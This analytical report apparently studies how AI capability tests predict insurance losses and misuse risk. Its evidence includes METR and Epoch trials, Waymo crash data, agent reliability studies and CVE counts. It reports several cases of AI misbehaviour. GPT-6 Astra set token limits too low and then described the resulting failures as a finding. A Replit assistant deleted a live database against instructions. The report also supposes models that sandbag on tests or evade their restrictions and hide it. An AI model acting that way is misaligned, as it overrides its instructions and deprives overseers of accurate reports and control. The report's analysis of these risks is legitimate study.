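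METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks both estimates probably understate the benefit.

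Many developers recruited for METR's trial no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them but doesn't help with the rest. AI saves 15% of the total time, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial measures no saving.

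A later pilot avoided the problem by letting everyone use AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models on a single task with a clear score, so its result can't be compared directly with the earlier 19% slowdown. But it suggests that more capable models now make their users more productive, at least on this kind of work. The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, so it isn't a reason to discount the abilities of current models.

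### Office work at Epoch

Epoch AI also tests models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October 2026 round in which six models attempted 11 tasks. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would and had one try at each task, without human help. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

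A score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch's researchers would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every task if a colleague had submitted it. The models may also have earned their points on the easier criteria. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

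Epoch graded newer models in November. Its researcher Kelly Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. An insurer who treated two clients' systems as equally capable because their models had the same index score could therefore be quite wrong. The exact gap is uncertain because Epoch used few tasks. The test is also harsher than the job in one respect, since a new employee can ask questions and revise a draft.

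Scores on other tests of paid work vary widely. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched human experts on GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic tasks from many occupations, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Slow adoption could also explain the muted effects, so they are weak evidence against the test. The Remote Labor Index measures how often a paying client would accept an AI agent's work on a whole freelance project, such as an architectural design or a video. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8%.

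### How tests overstate ability

A model may have seen the test during training. If it has memorised the answers to half the questions and gets 40% of the rest right, it scores 70%, but would score only 40% on new questions. Epoch checked for this when it tested models on *Slay the Spire*, a nearly ten-year-old strategy video game, by also having them play the sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the comparison is rough, but Astra clearly wasn't relying only on what it knew about the old game. Many benchmarks have no such check, and some have other faults. Of eight that Epoch had recently reviewed, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

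Test designers also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. A program can check in seconds whether code runs, but judging a research plan takes an expert's time. This matters because models are better at the easily graded tasks. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Biology tests similarly favour tidy material. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that many benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous pictures.

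Written tests leave out manual skill almost entirely. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. Professionals seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

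Results also depend on who asks the questions. Experts write benchmark questions with the right technical terms and the relevant details. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the people with access to models never showed them a picture of their work. But people who used the models more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

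### Gallagher Re's case against benchmarks

Gallagher Re, the reinsurance broker, thinks that these tests are a poor basis for underwriting. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarizes its five criticisms:

- Benchmarks measure performance instead of behaviour, so a model with a high score may still invent facts or misinterpret instructions in ways that create legal liability.
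- Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.
- Narrow testing encourages models to behave alike, which concentrates insurers' risk.
- Current methods don't measure whether many clients' systems could fail at the same time.
- Users can give a working system an unlimited variety of inputs, and fixed safeguards cannot cover them all.

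The criticism about simultaneous failure is probably the most important for an insurer. Suppose two AI systems each get 1% of tax returns wrong. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other fails on every return affected by one new tax rule. They get the same score, but the second could produce claims from hundreds of firms in the same month. The claim that narrow testing makes models alike is harder to assess. Models might be alike because developers train them on similar data, and insurers' risk would be concentrated anyway because most clients buy from a few providers.

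Gallagher Re also objects that some popular benchmarks are saturated, so they can't distinguish one client's risk from another's. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gets about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge. Harder tests can fix that and need not be expensive for an insurer. Running one broad set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, and an insurer could use the results to help set the price for every client that uses the model. But the results would still describe the model, not the client's own system. The system tests that Trout and colleagues propose address more of Gallagher Re's criticisms, although they can't cover every possible input either.

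Insurers may also be unable to test a model at all. Gallagher Re warns that if developers release their most advanced models only to selected partners and shut out independent evaluators, insurers will charge more or cover less.

### How tests understate ability

Tests can also miss abilities that a model has. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them what to do next. The best agents met only about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratory's actual decisions. Yet one-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge. A user experienced enough to give such a hint could get much more out of the same model than its score suggests. The official has to consider skilled attackers as well as novices, so these missed abilities matter as much as the failures in Active Site's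 trial.

A model's score also depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. The newer models on the Remote Labor Index had stronger scaffolding than the earlier ones, which may explain some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. If so, the earlier models could have scored above 2.5% with better scaffolding. Attackers can improve scaffolding after a model's release, without the developer changing anything.

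A small token budget can have the same effect. AISI found that its results kept improving with budgets up to 100 million tokens. AI systems that test other AI systems can also set the budget too low. When Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on some models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

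Epoch's workplace test has another downward bias. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but the average score then covers only the remaining tasks. If Epoch kept removing tasks as models mastered them, the score could stay at 65% while AI took over most of the work.

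The hardest case would be a model that can recognise a test and do worse on purpose. More testing would not necessarily help, because the rule of three applies only if the model performs as well in the test as it would in use. If it does worse whenever it recognises a test, even 300 failures in a row are no evidence about what it could do elsewhere. Testers can make their tasks look more like real use, but they would also need a way to tell whether the model was underperforming on purpose.

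### Why the error has no safe direction

The LabBench hints and AISI's token limits show that tests can also understate ability, because a determined attacker may get more out of a model than the testers did. The official therefore cannot safely treat a high score as a worst case and assume that the only errors will be false alarms.

A test that overstates ability leads the official to take too many precautions, but it leads the insurer to charge too little, because it makes the risk of accidents look too small. In the earlier example, the accountants' system got 1% of test returns wrong, which gave an expected cost of $20,000 a year. If the test returns were tidier than real ones and the true error rate was 3%, the expected cost would be $60,000, and a premium of $38,000 would not cover it.

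A standard discount, set by comparing test scores with practical trials to correct for the error, can suddenly become wrong because one bad step can stop a person who has everything else right. In Active Site's trial, 60 people with models requested materials for the DNA task and 12 completed it. If all 60 had used the right pieces and the right method, and 41% had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have completed it. Correcting the advice on that one step could have doubled the number of successes, even if the models' scores on virology tests had hardly changed.

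Trials are also too slow to keep the discount up to date. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, and the reanalysis of what had gone wrong appeared in November. By then, a forecaster who still discounted virology scores because of the trial would have been correcting for mistakes that the newest models no longer made.

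## How use, intent and safeguards change the effect of a capability gain

Even with a perfectly accurate test of a new model, the accountants' insurer would not know whether next year's losses will rise or fall, because clients may respond to a better model by using it more and trusting it with work where mistakes cost more. The same progress can also raise one kind of risk and lower another. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a study of American liability law and insurance, argues that advances in AI could shrink the market for car insurance while creating demand for cover against cyberattacks and the failures of AI agents.

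### Fewer failures but larger losses

For accidents, the accountants' formula reduces to three factors if a failure counts only when someone ends up paying for it:

expected loss = amount of use × failures per use × cost per failure

Suppose the accountants' system drafts 5,000 tax returns a year, one in 500 leads to a claim, and each claim costs $2,000. A better model then cuts failures per job by 80%. The firm is impressed, gives the model its payroll and bookkeeping as well, and lets it handle larger clients:

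| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs per year | 5,000 | 50,000 | × 10 |
| Failures per job | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,500 | × 0.2 |
| Cost per failure | $2,000 | $4,000 | × 2 |
| Expected loss per year | $20,000 | $80,000 | × 4 |
| Expected loss per job | $4.00 | $1.60 | × 0.4 |

The total loss quadruples although each job has become 60% cheaper to insure. An insurer who charges by the job could cut its price and still make money, but one who agreed to a flat yearly premium based on the old model would lose heavily. With ten times as much use and twice the cost per failure, failures per job would have to fall by 95% to keep the total unchanged.

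The firm as a whole may still be better off. If people used to do the other 45,000 jobs, they made mistakes too, and the firm no longer has those losses. An insurer that covers only the AI system sees its claims quadruple, while one that covers all of the firm's work might see them fall.

Failures per job can also rise while the model improves, because staff check its work less. If the old model made errors in 1% of returns and staff missed a fifth of those errors, 0.2% of returns led to a claim. If the new model halves the error rate but staff miss three fifths of the errors because they no longer read the drafts closely, 0.3% of returns lead to a claim.

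The harm a failure causes also depends on what the system has permission to do, as Xu and colleagues argued. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of an AI system doing a dangerous job and causing smaller losses than people do. The robotaxi company Waymo worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare liability claims against its driverless cars with claims against human drivers. Waymo (2024) reported that, over about 25 million miles, its cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than people driving recent cars with safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

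Newer figures from Waymo, which count crashes instead of claims, cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. That comes to about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo's cars had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, against an estimated 58 for human drivers. Three is few enough that luck could have played a part, but even if nine would have been typical, the reduction would still be 84%.

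Waymo publishes these figures itself, so an outside check is valuable. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The reduction in these reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The researchers could calculate rates only for Waymo, because its competitors do not publish how far their cars drive.

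Other drivers limit how much a better self-driving system can reduce crashes. According to *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the institute's announcement, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

These results don't directly measure the effect of a capability gain, because they compare Waymo with human drivers rather than with an older version of its own software. Waymo's restraint in deploying the cars probably also contributed a lot to the result. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The project began in 2009 and did not offer the public driverless rides until 2020, whereas an accountancy firm can give a model a new kind of work in an afternoon.

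Use is growing quickly here too. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) says the company wants five times as many cars by the end of 2027. If each car drives as far as now and the crash rate stays at 0.67, injury crashes will also rise fivefold. To keep the number of injury crashes steady, Waymo would have to cut its rate by another 80%, to about 0.13. Even without that cut, roads would become safer if the extra miles replaced human driving, but a forecaster who counted only robotaxi crashes would conclude that they had become more dangerous.

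Each crash may also cost more. An underwriter quoted in Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) warns that lower injury rates may not reduce liability losses in American courts, where juries sometimes make enormous awards. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi incidents put autonomous vehicle risk models under pressure* notes that repairs may cost more too. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries, has told its members to prepare for far fewer crashes but larger claims, as liability moves from drivers to manufacturers. With 90% fewer bodily injury claims, the average claim would have to cost ten times as much before Waymo's losses per mile matched those of human drivers. That seems unlikely for ordinary injuries, though a few huge verdicts can raise the average considerably.

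### Are more capable agents more reliable?

The evidence is less encouraging for AI agents that do office work. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 airline customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, made some tools fail and changed the format of the data, which let them measure several things that an average success rate leaves out.

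Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If it succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose two systems each get 90% of tax returns right. The first always fails on the same tenth of returns and scores 1. The second has a 10% chance of failing on each return, so over many attempts it scores 0.64.

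An accountancy firm would prefer the first system because the firm can learn which returns not to give it. An insurer that covers hundreds of such firms might prefer the second because it is less likely to fail for all of them at once.

Robustness is how much of its success rate an agent keeps when conditions change. If it completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% after someone rewords the instructions, it scores 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. Predictability concerns the agent's stated confidence and has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. An agent with good discrimination is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Calibration alone doesn't help the accountants much. An agent that reports 90% confidence for every return and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show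 which returns to check.

Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of rapid capability gains had brought only small improvements in overall reliability, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. The parts moved unevenly:

| Property | Change in newer models |
|---|---|
| Consistency of results | Still low, with little improvement |
| Coping with faulty tools and changed formats | Already near the top of the scale for most models |
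| Coping with reworded instructions | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Calibration | Clearly better |
| Discrimination | Better on the airline tasks, no better or worse on GAIA |
| Keeping to rules, such as checking a customer's identity | Clearly better |

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their attempts vary more.

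The study is consistent with falling failures per use. The researchers designed their scores to be separate from accuracy, and a model that fails half as often will usually cause fewer losses even if its failures are as erratic as before. But the study undermines the hope that the remaining failures are becoming easier to foresee, which matters most when a firm stops checking every draft. Rabanser and colleagues similarly say that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant and still be unfit to work alone.

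The researchers tested the models on only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, which is a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. The consistency results are still hard to dismiss. By the formula above, an agent that succeeded 99% of the time would score at least 0.96, so low scores also mean that these models are still far from 99% on these tasks.

### What misuse needs besides a capable model

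Cameron Brown and Daniel Carr of the reinsurer Ariel Re discuss Claude Mythos in Insurance Day's *AI, cyber risk and the pace of loss*. They distinguish between a capability, the intent to use it against somebody, and a successful attack, which they think people conflate. In their view, AI mostly affects the capability. The official worried about the power grid would still need to find out who wants to attack, whether they can get access to the model, whether its safeguards stop them, and whether the grid is worth the effort to them.

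**Intent.** A tool that gives more people the means to cause harm will reach more of the few who already want to, even if it changes nobody's intentions. Suppose one person in a million would black out a city if they could. If 1,000 people have the skill, the expected number with both the skill and the wish is 0.001. If AI gives the skill to ten million people, the expected number is ten. The calculation assumes that skill and malice are unrelated, which may be wrong in either direction, but it shows why an official should worry more about an ability spreading to novices than about experts getting slightly better.

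**Access.** Anthropic's early restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview kept the ability away from most attackers without weakening the model. Brown and Carr doubt that such limits hold for long against serious opponents, who can use models with downloadable weights or build their own. They expect restrictions to hinder less skilled attackers but do little to stop the others.

A forecaster therefore needs to track both the best model in existence and the best model that an attacker can use freely. If the second trails the first by nine months and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the second model's horizon is between a fifth and a sixth as long. Risk can jump when someone publishes a model's weights, even if frontier capability has not changed.

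Developers' safeguards include training models to refuse dangerous requests and running filters that block them. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a developer can close the account after the tenth try and an attacker can learn from each refusal, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. Even so, the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's biological survey expected strong protections and DNA screening to cancel most of the risk that AI added.

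Criminals who want money need victims who can pay, and they already have many ways to break in. Brown and Carr cite Google Cloud incident data in which attackers mostly exploited known weaknesses, and argue that better tools add little for criminals who can make a living with old ones. States have different aims and may gain more from advanced methods. A large capability gain might therefore change the risk to the power grid considerably while ransomware gangs behave much as before.

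The grid is also harder to defend than most targets. AI tools help software companies find flaws before they release a product, so constantly updated systems are getting safer. Industrial equipment benefits little because it often runs for decades on old software that operators cannot easily patch. An improvement in AI's ability to find flaws can therefore lower the risk to a software company while raising it for a power station.

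### How steady progress can produce a sudden jump

As in the ransomware model, the chances of success at each step of an attack multiply. Take ten independent steps with the same success rate:

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The left-hand column shows steady progress, but the right-hand column barely changes until the success rate at each step reaches about 70%, after which the attack quickly becomes practical.

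The jump is sharper if a single ability is missing. Suppose a model completes each of nine steps 95% of the time but can never do the tenth. Its average score is 85.5%, but its chance of completing the attack is zero. A new version then does the tenth step half the time. The average rises five points, to 90.5%, while the chance of a complete attack rises from zero to 32%. Something like this happened when Claude Mythos Preview completed the AISI cyber range that no earlier model had finished.

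Races between attackers and defenders can have the same effect. Suppose a company takes 14 days to install a patch after a flaw becomes public, and attackers need 40 days to write code that exploits the flaw. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 20 days, the company still patches in time. If AI halves it again, to ten days, the company is exposed for four days for each such flaw. Brown and Carr think Claude Mythos matters mainly because it leaves defenders less time, and they regard it as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a break with them. They may well be right about the capability, but the acceleration could still abruptly increase losses for a company that used to patch just in time.

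People can make these jumps smaller by doing the steps that the model can't. A team with an expert in industrial control systems doesn't have to wait for AI to learn about them, so skilled groups become dangerous before novices do. Total risk may therefore rise in several smaller jumps. A forecaster can get some warning by scoring the model on each step separately and tracking its weakest step, which an average would hide. Even a step-by-step test will miss a jump if attackers find a route that avoids the hard step.

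### What a system tends to do

With loss of control, nobody has to intend the harm. The danger depends on what an AI system tends to do as well as on what it can do, and a simple version of the calculation has a separate factor for each:

expected events = number of tasks × chance that the system attempts something harmful × chance that the attempt succeeds

Suppose an old model tries to get around its restrictions on one task in 1,000 and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts, or on one task in 10,000. A new, far more capable model succeeds in half of its attempts, but better training has cut those attempts to one task in 10,000. It therefore succeeds on one task in 20,000, half the old model's rate. If people give the new model ten times as many tasks, the total number of successes is still five times higher.

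The AI agents behind the hacking attacks that Anthropic admitted in August 2026 could hack, but so could other agents that never carried out such attacks, so a test of hacking skill could not have told them apart. Reliability scores might not help either. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. They found that newer models break fewer rules, which is mildly reassuring, but they measured this in ordinary customer service, where an agent has little to gain from breaking out of its restrictions.

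Rare tendencies are difficult to measure. By the rule of three, 3,000 test runs without a harmful attempt are consistent with a rate of up to one in 1,000. At that rate, a company that runs 100,000 tasks a day could see 100 harmful attempts a day.

Greater capability may also make warning signs rarer while the danger grows. A weak system that tries to get around a restriction will usually fail, and somebody will notice. A stronger one that tries equally often will fail less often and may be better at hiding what it did.

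### How quickly use can grow

Risk depends on use, so it matters how quickly people adopt a new model's capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than progress in capability will. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

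Narayanan and Kapoor set out the background to this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argued that adoption lags behind invention, largely because organisations are careful where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic, which did well in the company's own tests but much worse in hospitals. Such failures make hospitals slow to trust the next tool. Waymo's 11 years of work before it opened to the public fit the same pattern.

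If they are right, the accountants' insurer has more time than the capability curves suggest. A tenfold rise in use might take five years instead of one, and the insurer would see claims from the early years before most of the growth happened. However, an accountancy firm can start using a new model without the regulatory approval or new equipment that a hospital may need, and when a provider updates its model, every client may get the new version on the same day.

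Attackers face even fewer constraints, because they don't need a safety committee's permission. Brown and Carr write that criminals who might once have taken weeks to exploit a disclosed flaw could now do so within days or hours. They expect more frequent incidents, and more losses that hit many companies at nearly the same time because those companies run the same software. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, objects more broadly that people like the essay's view of AI because they would prefer it to be true, and that superintelligent AI would bring far larger changes than the essay allows for.

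The two sides are partly talking about different things. Kapoor and colleagues are mainly concerned with how institutions absorb AI. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient to attacks instead of relying on keeping the models from attackers. Brown and Carr list many obstacles that still make attacks fail. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect accidents in hospitals and on roads to grow more slowly than capability, but a poor reason to expect the same of cyberattacks. The organisational delay that Kapoor and colleagues describe can even make cyberattacks worse, because a power company may take two years to approve new security software while its attackers can switch to a new model the day they get it.

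## Whether recorded harm has grown in step with capability

Use, intent and safeguards can all weaken the link between capability and harm. METR's time horizon grew about 90-fold between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and recorded AI incidents rose every year over the same period. This is only weak evidence that gains in capability led to more harm, because almost anything else that grew in those years would also correlate with incidents.

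### Why two rising lines prove little

Suppose a capability score doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, while a town's bicycle sales grow by 10% a year, from 100 to 146. The correlation between the two is 0.95, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. If a forecaster first takes logarithms of both series, a common step with quantities that grow by percentages, the correlation is exactly 1. The two series are correlated because both grew over the same period, even though AI has no effect on bicycle sales.

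Comparing changes in capability and harm is more informative than comparing their levels. If capability causes harm, harm should grow faster after a jump in capability. This comparison requires uneven growth in capability, so a sudden jump like Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is more useful to a forecaster than several years of smooth progress.

The forecaster should also write down the prediction, including the expected delay, before checking the data, because it is otherwise too easy to find a match. Someone who tries four delays on each of five measures of harm makes 20 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of matching by luck, the chance of at least one lucky match is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰, assuming the comparisons are independent). The delay must make sense for the type of harm, since a hacker can use a new model within days but a lawsuit may not be filed for two years.

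Finally, the test needs a measure of usage, because growing use can raise the number of incidents without any change in capability.

### Incidents per use

The insurer AIUC tried to include usage in the comparison by finding an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. It built one index of incidents and one of usage, and set both to 1 in 2023. Trout and colleagues describe the analysis in an appendix to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

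The incident index averages four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits over generative AI, OpenAI's disclosures about content moderation, and Anthropic's disclosures about banned accounts and reported content. The usage index averages the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens AI providers process, and business spending on model access. Business spending counts twice because the other series mostly reflect consumers.

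| | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | about × 90 |
| Usage index | 1 | 19.26 | × 19.26 |
| Incident index | 1 | 3.77 | × 3.77 |
| Incidents per unit of use | 1 | 0.196 | down 80% |

Total incidents rose about 3.77-fold because use grew 19.26-fold while incidents per use fell to 0.196 of their earlier level. The accountants' total losses similarly rose when they gave a better model more work.

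A forecaster who assumed in 2023 that incidents would grow in proportion to time horizons would have predicted about 24 times too many for 2025. One who assumed that they would grow in proportion to use would have predicted five times too many. Assuming no change would have been more accurate than either, giving a figure too low by a factor of just under four. These errors are a serious problem for forecasts that scale ordinary losses directly with capability.

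The three yearly data points don't rule out an effect from capability, since better models may be one reason people use AI so much more. But there are too few points to separate that effect from the effects of price, marketing and habit.

#### How solid the 80% fall is

AIUC recalculated the ratio after dropping each of the nine series in turn, and then each possible pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception omits both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, leaving only company disclosures on the incident side. Most of those disclosures have no figures for 2023, and the incident index rises to 145.8. Trout and colleagues attribute this rise mainly to the missing data.

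This is a useful check that no single series produces the result. But the 45 versions reuse the same nine series, so a bias that affects most of them would remain in every recalculation. The most obvious such bias is underreporting. If people reported one incident in ten in 2023 and one in 50 in 2025, true incidents per use would hardly have changed. Trout and colleagues suspect that reporting has become less complete as AI has become routine, and that this outweighs the increase in reports from growing interest in AI. A fivefold drop in the reporting rate within two years would be large, so some of the improvement is probably real.

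The result also depends on how use is measured. Reasoning models use far more tokens per answer than older models did, and Google now runs AI on every search, so token counts can rise sharply without people giving AI much more to do. Business spending grew 25-fold while incidents in the public database roughly doubled, so the ratio of incidents to spending fell by 91%.

The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller fall than the combined index, which fell by an average of 56% a year. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%. The two OpenAI figures have the advantage of covering roughly the same users, but the company may have become better at catching violations, which would hide some of the improvement.

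This should reassure the accountants' insurer only a little. The incident index mixes lawsuits with account bans that may have prevented harm, and it contains little about mistakes inside businesses. It counts 173 lawsuits over three years, but Trout and colleagues elsewhere cite a figure of about 800 suits by American consumers in 2025 alone. They call their conclusion directional and draw a modest recommendation from it, that insurers should try to charge clients according to how much AI they use, because use often jumps when a company moves from a trial to everyday operation.

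### Are the worst cases becoming costlier?

Losses can rise while the incident rate falls if each incident costs more. On AIUC's figures, the average cost per incident would have had to rise more than fivefold between 2023 and 2025 (19.26 ÷ 3.77 ≈ 5.1) for losses per use to increase.

Trout and colleagues cite wrongful death suits as a sign of rising costs. They think each suit could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, because the defendants are rich and the victims were young.

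However, the worst incident on record tends to be worse when there are more incidents, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. Under the power law from the earlier example, where the share of losses above x million dollars is x^(−1.1), having 3.77 times as many incidents makes the typical largest loss 3.77^(1/1.1), or about 3.3, times as large, even if each incident is no more dangerous than before. Trout and colleagues' examples therefore can't show that the distribution of losses has changed. A better test would be whether the share of incidents costing more than a fixed amount, such as $1 million, rises from year to year, but that requires cost data that insurers lack.

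People are giving AI agents permission to do more, which is still a good reason to expect failures to cause larger losses, but the record of losses is too sparse to confirm that they are growing.

### Software flaws after Claude Mythos Preview

Cybersecurity allows a much better test because organisations count the relevant events every month, the numbers are large, and the models' ability to find flaws jumped at a known date.

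Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list in which authorised organisations number security flaws found in software. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* counts 47,801 new entries in 2025 and 100,928 in 2026 up to 21 November. In October 2026 there were 17,004, four times as many as in October 2025.

FIRST, a non-profit association of security teams, forecasts the number of CVEs each year, largely from past counts. The method had worked well, with an error of 7.48% for 2025, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast*. For 2026, FIRST's central estimate was 59,427, as Quinn (2026) reports in *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers*. One of the forecasters told Computer Weekly that there was also a 10% chance of more than 118,000. If new entries keep coming at November's daily rate, the 2026 total will be about 124,000.

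This supports one of the more cautious uses of the capability proxy. In April, anyone who followed AI models' hacking skills had reason to think a forecast based on past counts was out of date, and it was. But they could not tell from the jump how large the effect would be. In June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the forecast had risen only to about 66,000 (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*). More than 66,000 new entries appeared between 1 July and 21 November alone.

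AI is not the only cause. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also points to numbering organisations clearing their backlogs and to open-source projects that nobody had examined closely before. Changes in reporting alone can have large effects. Epoch AI notes that after the Linux project gained the right to issue CVE numbers in February 2024, it assigned them to thousands of bug fixes.

More importantly, a newly listed flaw doesn't mean that anyone has been harmed. The flaw was usually in the software already, and discovering it makes people safer if defenders fix it before attackers find it.

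### How many flaws attackers used

The number of flaws that attackers exploit is a closer measure of harm, and it has grown much more slowly than the number of published flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose 45%. The 10% increase is small enough to be due to chance. If the events are independent, the difference between two counts of this size has a standard deviation of about 31 (√(450 + 495)), and the actual difference was about 45.

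In the first half of 2026, newly exploited flaws were equal to 1.4% of newly published ones (CVEs), down from 1.9% a year earlier (Garrity (2026), in *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*) and 2.7% in the second half of 2023. The ratio has roughly halved in two and a half years, so there is no reason to treat it as constant. If 1.4% did hold for all the CVEs published so far in 2026, about 1,400 of them would be exploited, compared with 884 exploited flaws in the whole of 2025.

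Other counts suggest a larger rise in attacks, at least of one kind:

| Count | 2025 | 2026 | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: all exploited flaws | 127 | 141 (January–August) | up 67% |
| Google: zero-days | 8 a month | 11 a month (January–August) | up 38% |
| VulnCheck: exploited by the day of publication | 256 | 116 (January–June) | down 9% |
| VulnCheck: first exploited 1–31 days after publication | 80 | 75 (January–June) | up 88% |

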